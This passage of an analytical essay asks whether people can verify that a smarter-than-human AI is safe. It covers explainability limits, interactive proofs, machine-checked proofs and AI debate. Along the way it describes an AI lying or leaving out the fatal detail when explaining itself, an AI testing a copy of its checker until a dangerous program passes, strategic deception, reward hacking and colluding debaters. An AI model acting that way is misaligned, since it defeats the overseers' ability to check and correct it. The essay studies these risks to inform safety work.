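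*strong uncontainability* also discusses how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI running in a sealed-off computing environment without rich output channels. It gives 20% and 80% as possible answers without choosing between them. Even 80% confidence would leave a one-in-five chance of failure, far from the standards that supporters of prohibition have in mind. But these numbers are only illustrations, and better knowledge of physics and computer hardware could justify higher confidence.

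More time to think would only partly help people foresee what a smarter agent will do. Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely faster than ours, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. Given enough time, people could work through the faster mind's plans. To show why time might not be enough for the other kind, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Tools that people had reason to trust might help more than extra time.

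One part of the limit looks permanent. Nobody can use a model of the world to prove that the model leaves nothing out, so confidence in it always rests on experience. Bridge engineers have the same problem, but an effect missing from their model will usually cause harm only by chance, whereas a superintelligence might look for such an effect if it stood to gain from it.

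## Would a superintelligence's reasoning be beyond human understanding?

The tenth-century inspector could have judged the air conditioner correctly after learning some physics. A superintelligence might use ideas that no human could ever learn. If people must understand a system's decisions to verify that it is safe, such ideas would be a permanent obstacle.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims of this kind. Unexplainability means that, for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, people could not completely understand any completely accurate explanation. If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to people, the two definitions are logically equivalent, because both mean that some decisions have no explanation with both properties.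 Yampolskiy argues for them differently, basing unexplainability on the size of an accurate explanation and incomprehensibility on the limits of human intelligence.

### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that decides on loans from a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and network weights would be accurate, but it would just be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. If the bank mentions only the one or two most important facts, it leaves out at least 98 others that also affected the decision.

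He generalises this by treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the system and its data. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Most strings can hardly be shortened, and no method can shorten more than one in 500 of them by at least ten bits. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole models. It treats an explanation as a second model that tries to reproduce the original's outputs, and concludes that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the original must make some errors.

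If we count errors on every possible input, this claim is close to true by definition, because a shorter program with exactly the same outputs would lower the original's complexity too. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. If somebody can repeat its training exactly, the training program and its random starting numbers completely describe the finished network. That description is far shorter than the network's list of weights, but it doesn't explain any of AlphaZero's moves. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who note that this kind of complexity measures the amount of information, not the difficulty of understanding it.

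The counting argument also concerns arbitrary strings, while an explanation of one decision has to account only for that decision. Suppose the bank's system adds up points and refuses a loan if the total is negative. An applicant's credit record contributes −60 points and their income −25, and the other 98 facts can add at most 50. The total can't be higher than −35, so the credit record and the income guarantee a refusal, whatever the other facts are. This short explanation is also a proof. If the other facts could add 100 points, the same explanation wouldn't guarantee a refusal. So some decisions have short, sufficient explanations and others may not, and the counting argument doesn't show how many of a superintelligence's decisions would be of each kind.

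Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only explainable decisions, but objects that it would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could itself be dangerous. This is a real drawback, though people who insist on verification might well accept it.

### Are some ideas too hard for anyone?

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from differences between people. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from gets a simplified answer, and universities test applicants because some courses are too hard for some students. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest adult to be larger still, and predicts that nobody could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since no person has ever scored that high. But IQ only ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, so rare that we would expect nobody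 who has ever lived to reach it. No test can be calibrated at that level, and there is no established way to assign an IQ to a concept.

Yampolskiy also points to the limits of human memory. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He compares people to finite automata, which cannot recognise some patterns that machines with more memory can. For example, a finite automaton can't check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth, because it runs out of states to count them. But a person can do it with pencil and paper. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy grants that written notes and narrow AI tools can help people do better, though he thinks a significant gap would remain.

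He also argues that a human mind has finitely many states and so can never fully understand a mind that has many more. By the same reasoning, nobody could fully understand a program that counts from one to a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), because it passes through far more states than any brain has. But most people understand such a program at once.

His appeal to Gödel's theorem is no stronger. He maps an AI's decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation because some true conjectures have no proof. But once a program has reached a decision, a record of its steps proves that the input leads to that decision. The record may be far too long to read, which is the problem of size again. Gödel's theorem might rule out a proof that the decision was the best one, but a decision can be safe without being the best.

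Some ideas may still be too hard for any human to understand, since many people never master ideas that others find easy. This is a reasonable guess from experience, but none of these arguments proves it.

### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth proved in 2006 and explained for a wider audience in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a machine or a group of both, and a program S that tries to solve halting problems. A may make mistakes about other programs. According to the theorem, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems.

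The requirements on what A can deduce are demanding. For every program P, A must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about P, and to prove what the answer is whenever such a proof exists. A must also be able to prove that everything S outputs is an attempt at an answer, and to draw a few simple conclusions from these facts.

The proof reuses the self-defeating program from Turing's proof, with S in place of the supposed halting checker. If S gives an answer about this program, the answer is wrong, and A can prove this and give the correct one. If S never answers, the program waits forever, and A can prove that it never halts. In both cases, A solves a halting problem that S does not.

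If S is a superintelligence that correctly answers every halting problem people can solve, then people can't deduce all the facts about S that the theorem requires. The same is true if S is an exact simulation of A, so no agent can know itself this completely by deduction. Charlesworth accepts that his theorem alone seems to restrict only this deductive self-knowledge. To extend it to understanding in general, he needs what he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The thesis is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it accurately. Charlesworth takes no position on whether this is true. Yampolskiy further infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

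A proof of safety doesn't require knowing, for each of infinitely many programs, whether a superintelligence would correctly say if it halts. One fact on Charlesworth's list, that every output is an attempt at an answer, is much more like a safety property. The theorem doesn't rule out people proving this fact about a system that is far better than they are at halting problems. For example, the proof is one sentence long if the last step of S blocks every output except "halts" and "does not halt".

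### A short proof about a program too long to read

As with program C's speed limit, a short proof can settle one question about a program that nobody understands. Suppose a chemical plant has 100 tanks, each with room for 10,000 litres, and the tanks contain 10,000 litres of liquid in total. An AI has written the program that controls the pumps. The program has a billion lines, which it repeats for ever, and every line has the same form:

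```
Program D, line 612,004,117:
    if <a formula with 5,000 sensor readings> is true:
        move up to 20 litres from tank 61 to tank 8
```

A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to read the program, and might understand none of the formulas. But we can prove that no tank will ever overflow. Every line takes liquid out of one tank and puts the same amount into another, so the total stays at 10,000 litres. No tank can contain less than nothing, so none can contain more than 10,000 litres. The proof assumes that the pumps and pipes work and that all billion lines have this form. A short script that people can understand can check the form of the lines.

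The fixed total is an accurate and easy-to-follow explanation of why the tanks never overflow. Yampolskiy's claim that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable" is true only if an accurate explanation has to include every detail of the system. To conclude that nobody can verify a superintelligence, he would also need to show that its safety depends on details that nobody can summarise.

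### What a short explanation leaves out

Its safety might well depend on such details. Suppose tank 61 contains acid and tank 8 contains bleach. Line 612,004,117 could then release poisonous chlorine gas, and the proof about overflowing would still be correct. If people know the two liquids are dangerous together, they can have the script check that no series of lines brings them into the same tank. If they don't know, they have no reason to look for this danger, and they can accept the proof without reading any of the billion lines, including the fatal one.

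An explanation that is accurate on average can hide the same kind of danger. *The Limits of AI Explainability* averages the error over the inputs that a model is likely to receive. Suppose a model is harmless on all of these inputs but does something complicated and harmful on some other input. The explanation "this model is always harmless" then has an average error of zero, even though it is much simpler than the model and omits the harmful behavior, which is what people most need to know about. This is a counterexample to the theorem unless the average covers every possible input.

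In the plant, people chose the question and worked out the answer from the program itself, but an AI explaining its own decisions chooses which details to include and which to leave out. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to particular people's mental capacity. It could also mislead them without lying, by leaving out the important fact.

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute, objected that incomplete explanations need not make a system unsafe. Adults always leave things out when they explain their decisions to children, yet good parents act in their children's interest. Yampolskiy agreed that an AI could act like such a parent, but replied that people would then have given up control to it. He also said that explanations would leave out a larger share of each decision as the gap in intelligence grew.

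The share omitted is a poor guide to the danger. The proof about program D omits nearly everything and is still conclusive, while an explanation that omits a single line might omit the fatal one. Perry's comparison doesn't help with verification either. A young child with good parents is safe without being able to check that they are good, but people would need better evidence about a superintelligence than the child has about its parents.

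### Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

Chess is a good place to test whether human understanding has a fixed ceiling, because programs have long been stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

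The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers the network computes when it evaluates a position. To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

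The next two tests removed most of the candidates. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning that training on examples helped an earlier version of the network, which hadn't yet learned the concept, choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest by keeping only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The discarded concepts weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

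Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They solved the puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, without the players' names. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

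| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which in one variation makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square, and called AlphaZero's detour "clever" after seeing the calculations. On this concept, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

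All four players improved, but one by just a single puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may partly have learned AlphaZero's general style. However, the student networks improved less when they trained on random positions, which suggests that the choice of concepts matters. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

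In 2023 Schut and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". In the abstract of the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues more cautiously claim that discovering AlphaZero's concepts and teaching them to people is possible at the highest human level. The experiment supports this narrower claim, because it showed that people, or at least experts, could learn at least some concepts they hadn't understood before the lesson. But part of AlphaZero's strength comes from the amount it can calculate, and Schut and colleagues note that nobody can transfer that to a person.

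The results are less encouraging for safety than for chess. AlphaZero had no reason to hide its plans, and players who try out a chess idea risk only losing a game. Schut and colleagues could also discard any concept they couldn't teach to another network. People checking a superintelligence would have to understand whichever concepts its dangerous plans relied on, even the hardest to teach. Better tools for reading a model's internals might make more of those concepts teachable, but nobody knows how many would still be impossible to teach.

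## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

In October 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out a multiplication on a blackboard in front of his colleagues:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

The result is 2⁶⁷ − 1, which Marin Mersenne listed as prime in 1644. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal the factors. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them. Anyone who can multiply can check them in a few minutes, without knowing how he searched.

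This suggests a reply to the claim that people can't verify what they can't understand. A judge might be able to check a superintelligence's answers even if nobody could learn some of the ideas it used to reach them.

### Certificates

Cole's factors are a certificate, which is information that makes a "yes" answer to an NP problem quick to check. One NP problem is whether a given number has a factor between 2 and a billion. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

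Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. If P and NP were the same, a computer could find in polynomial time any certificate it could check in polynomial time. The general advantage of checking over finding therefore depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP. In some particular cases, though, checking is easier whether or not the conjecture is true. For example, someone looking for a number in an unsorted list of a million may have to read the whole list, but someone who is told its position can check it by reading one entry.

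If P equalled NP, that might not be bad for safety, because a checker could then answer questions such as "Does any prompt make this model leak its secret?" in polynomial time without help. But polynomial time can still be impractically long. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, and it needs about 10²⁴⁸ steps when n = 300.

Experts may also have overestimated how wide the gap is. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables makes a simple kind of formula true. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer has checked a slightly weaker version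 of the result, which would still refute the hypothesis, and that the two people who formulated the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review. The claimed method is slower than polynomial, so it wouldn't show that P equals NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people already solve SAT problems "all the time in practice" and use them to verify other things.

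A more serious weakness of certificates for verifying safety is that a harmless system may not have a short one. But a checker who can ask questions doesn't always need a certificate.

### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker doesn't trust the prover and chooses some questions at random. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker. If the claim is false, any prover, however intelligent, has only a small chance of convincing the checker.

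One of the simplest protocols is about graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs, A and B, are really different, meaning that no renumbering of the dots turns A into B. With 60 dots there are about 8 × 10⁸¹ renumberings, so the checker can't try them all. Instead, the two repeat these steps:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
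2. The checker renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If A and B are really different, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same graph with different numbering, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and less than one in a trillion for 40. After enough correct answers, the checker is almost certain that the graphs differ, without learning what the difference is.

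A smarter prover can't cheat any better, because the scrambled graph contains no information about the coin. But a prover that could see the coin, for example by monitoring the checker's computer, would pass every round. So the guarantee depends on correct assumptions about what the prover can observe.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time checker can confirm every "yes" answer by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs can therefore do far more than compare graphs. They work for everything in NP, and also for coNP problems such as whether a network is harmless on every input.

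To see how a few questions can cover so many inputs, take a system with 300 yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a polynomial f equals 1 for every harmful setting of the inputs and 0 for every harmless one. The prover claims that f adds up to 0 over all 2³⁰⁰ settings. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so a positive total can't reduce to 0.

The prover first sends a polynomial g whose only variable is the first input, and which is supposed to give the sum of f over all the other inputs. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0, then sets the first input to a random number r below the prime. The prover must then show in the same way that the remaining sum equals g(r). After 300 rounds every input has a value, and the checker calculates f once, without help, to see whether the result matches the prover's last claim.

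To pass the first check with a false claim, the prover must send a false g. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false g almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random r, and the prover must then defend another false claim. If d is at most 100, the chance that a false g gives the correct value at r in any of the 300 rounds is at most 300 × 100/2³⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁸⁵.

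So a weak checker could confirm that a system is harmless on every input, even if no short certificate exists. But an honest prover may have to add up around 2³⁰⁰ values to write its first message, and even a superintelligence, being a physical machine, couldn't do that by brute force. If it knew a shortcut, it might be able to present the shortcut as an ordinary proof. The protocol also needs the polynomial f, which people can write only if they can define harm precisely.

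### What two provers could show

A detective learns more from two suspects in separate rooms than from one, because their stories have to match. Computer scientists have studied the same idea in interactive proofs, where a verifier questions separate provers. Some proposals for having AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge also draw on interactive proofs.

In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved the strongest result about such provers, MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker can confirm "yes" answers by questioning several provers who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on these particles can match more closely than any prearranged answers could. RE is the class of problems for which a search eventually confirms every "yes" answer, though it may run for ever if the answer is "no". The halting problem is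 in RE because if a program halts, running it will eventually confirm that.

Two unlimited provers of this kind could therefore convince a weak checker that a program halts, even if the program runs for longer than the age of the universe before halting. But no such method exists for convincing the checker that a program never halts. If one did, "never halts" would be in RE too. We could then search for confirmation of both answers at once, and one of the searches would always end. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

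The claim that a program never does harm has the same form as the claim that it never halts. Provers with unlimited computing power could expose every program that eventually does something recognisably harmful, but even they couldn't prove that every harmless program is harmless. Like Turing's theorem, this limit applies to programs in general, not to any particular one. Real provers have limited computing power, so the result that every harmful program could be exposed has little practical use.

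### Mathematics that a computer checks

AI-written mathematics is the nearest existing example of an untrusted prover and a weaker checker. The checker is usually Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a small program to check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

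OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one by late November. For the rest, readers have to rely on the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts on number theory. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he says that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had been verified in Lean.

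OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

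Human checking has been much slower. In late November, nobody had yet confirmed the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the proof simplifies, said in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. OpenAI has also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other people couldn't check it.

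A much larger proof passed its checks within a day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero and has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Claimed proofs appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a version that people could read. Reading one line a second nonstop would take more than six months.

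Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, checked the proof. They ran several independent checkers, in case one had a flaw, and two came with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also checked an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. They then certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the certification covers the original hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. It also quotes James Maynard, a leading number theorist, as saying that no human fully understands the proof yet.

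The certification also confirmed a claim from October. One of OpenAI's manuscripts reportedly shows that the zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input is above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's proof is wrong.

The Riemann proof shows that people can verify a result without understanding it. It shows less about safety, because the Riemann hypothesis was already a precise question.

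### What a proof checker can't check

A proof checker can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm the claim at the top of a file but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. People could check this quickly here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

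Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof may differ from the published one. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, followed by 17 hours of translating the solution into Lean and checking it. Anders Hansen and his team at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the published paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied in Hindustan Times that the model may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

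A small mistake in a statement can make a proof of it worthless. Suppose the specification for a self-driving car is that the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the braking distance is never negative. If an engineer writes both distances in Lean as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result can't go below zero, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is then true of every car, including one that is about to crash, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

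People can find such mistakes if the statements are short enough to read. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) points out that when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, checking the translation meant reading twelve formal statements instead of a 249-page document. Mathematicians had been discussing most of those problems for years, so they knew how the problems should be stated. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a superintelligence to be safe. If people let the AI write one, they would have to check it for omissions as well as errors, and no proof checker can detect which dangers the statement leaves out.

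## Can people check that a smarter AI is safe?

Cole's colleagues could check his factors because they agreed on what a factor was and needed to do only one multiplication. The claim that an AI is safe is much harder to check because it covers every situation the AI might encounter, people don't agree on what safety requires, and the evidence may come from a system whose goals are better served if the checkers reach the wrong conclusion.

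### One flaw or none

One situation in which a system behaves dangerously is enough to show that it is unsafe, and whoever finds that situation can usually show it to others. There may be no equally short way to show that a system is safe, unless its design allows one, as the design of the chemical plant's pump program did.

AI can help people find flaws. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

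When AI critics stop reporting bugs in a program, people still don't know whether any remain. Suppose a program has 20 dangerous bugs, and a critic has a 90% chance of finding each. People would fix 18 on average, but the chance that they fix all 20 is only 12%. With three equally good critics working independently, the chance rises to 98%. But critics trained on similar data might all miss the same bugs, and then the second and third would add little.

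These figures assume that the bugs are accidents. Now suppose that a checker wrongly approves 1% of dangerous programs and an AI is trying to get one approved. If the AI can try out programs on a copy of the checker, it has a 63% chance of finding a dangerous one that passes within 100 attempts, and a 99% chance within 459. People can then learn almost nothing from the 1% error rate about whether the program they receive is safe. Whether an AI would try this depends on its goals, which it may hide. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error.

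### Christiano and Wentworth

Yudkowsky has argued that people couldn't verify the most important work a powerful AI might do for them, such as research on making later AIs safe. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is probably wrong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. For example, someone who could never design a computer chip can run programs on one to see whether it works.

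In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) gives almost no credence to the view that solutions are generally easy to verify, which he attributes to Christiano, who, like him, works on AI safety. Wentworth thinks most of the things in his own house are worse than they need to be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, he has often had a sore neck, and only worked out later that his chair, desk and screen had kept it at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects flaws to go unnoticed and unfixed in the same way when people delegate safety research to AI.

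Several people replied that Wentworth had misdescribed the dispute. Christiano claims that checking something is easier than producing it, and one of them pointed out that a refrigerator's hidden flaws would count against this only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. That seems right, since anyone can check that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one.

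But checking a design could be much easier than producing it and still be too slow for most purposes, as it would be if designing a safe superintelligence took a thousand years of expert work and checking the design took a hundred. In the discussion below his essay, Wentworth makes the narrower claim that people can't safely leave the work to AI if their survival depends on even one property that is hard to verify. His candidates include whether a system deceives people strategically, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" matches ours in unfamiliar cases.

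One defender of Christiano's side answered that people can detect many forms of deception, learn from them how often their training methods produce deceptive systems, and stop until they understand the problem better. But the same defender agreed that if developers are committed to building a powerful AI now, the chance that this kind of selection would be enough is "pretty low". By the standards that supporters of prohibition use, the two sides are closer than their slogans make them seem.

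Wentworth argues that complexity theory can't settle the question, because most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he has no idea how to write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him, given his long-term values. A reply refined this argument by comparing the refrigerator problem with counting all the settings that make a logical formula true. Counting them is probably outside NP too, but anybody can describe a slow way to do it. Nobody can describe any method for choosing the best refrigerator, however slow, so more computing power wouldn't help. Nor would it help people check that an AI is safe until somebody specifies what "safe" means.

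Christiano's evidence comes from fields where failures usually show up. He accepts that AI may be different, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving the alignment problem, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a similar distinction within safety research. The speaker is most optimistic about automating the parts that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and hopes to use the results to automate the more conceptual parts. His plan depends on how much the first kind of research can reveal about the second, which we can't learn from Christiano's examples or Wentworth's household goods.

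### How much would people have to explain?

Even if people knew what they wanted, they would have to convey it to the AI. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this would take. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect the same score on each objective to within a tolerance ε. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

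M × N² × log(1/ε).

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

For one person and one AI with a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text, ignoring a constant factor. Communication becomes impossible in practice only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if people want a separate standard for each of 2³⁰⁰ situations.

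Nayebi also proves a higher bound for agents that first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way and change their minds only gradually. The communication they need also grows in proportion to the number of possible states. That number is unmanageably large even if a state is just a short prompt. Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling can do even worse, because they don't learn about a rare state until they encounter it. If a danger arises in one situation in a trillion, they need about a trillion samples to encounter it. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way nobody intended, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many states.

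That conclusion goes beyond the proofs, which construct particular objectives and starting beliefs for which agreement is hard to reach. It may be easy in other cases. People can also learn about rare states without sampling them, as the proof of program C's speed limit shows. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, because people and an AI could expect the same score for every plan and all be wrong.

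Despite these results, Nayebi calls alignment tractable in principle and advises people to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the states where mistakes would do the most harm. This is sensible advice about specifications, although a short list of objectives is useful only if it includes everything that matters.

### Two AIs and a judge

Leike's critic looks for bugs in a finished program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the critic an opponent. Two AIs receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements about it. A person then judges which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, often with help from other AI systems.

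A chess problem shows how debate could help a judge. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win within the next ten moves. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, a full proof has to cover 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences of replies. In a debate, one AI plays White, another plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. The first AI can force a win if the claim is true, and the second can prevent one if it is false. The judge only has to know the rules and recognise a win.

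Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge who works in polynomial time and checks an answer directly can settle questions in NP. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to a debate between two AIs that play perfectly. Interactive proofs also reach PSPACE, but they protect the checker against any dishonest prover, while a debate protects the judge only if the opponent is able and willing to object. If both AIs miss the same flaw, or agree to keep quiet about it, the judge won't learn about it.

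Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of each picture. The debaters saw the whole picture, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But every picture had a known correct answer, and a classifier doesn't get tired, flattered or frightened as a person might.

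The theoretical result also requires the honest debater to play perfectly, which may take far more computing time than anyone has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this requirement. In outline, one AI works through a computation and writes down the steps, and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. If the computation has a billion steps, both AIs may have to carry out all of them, but the judge has to check only the disputed one.

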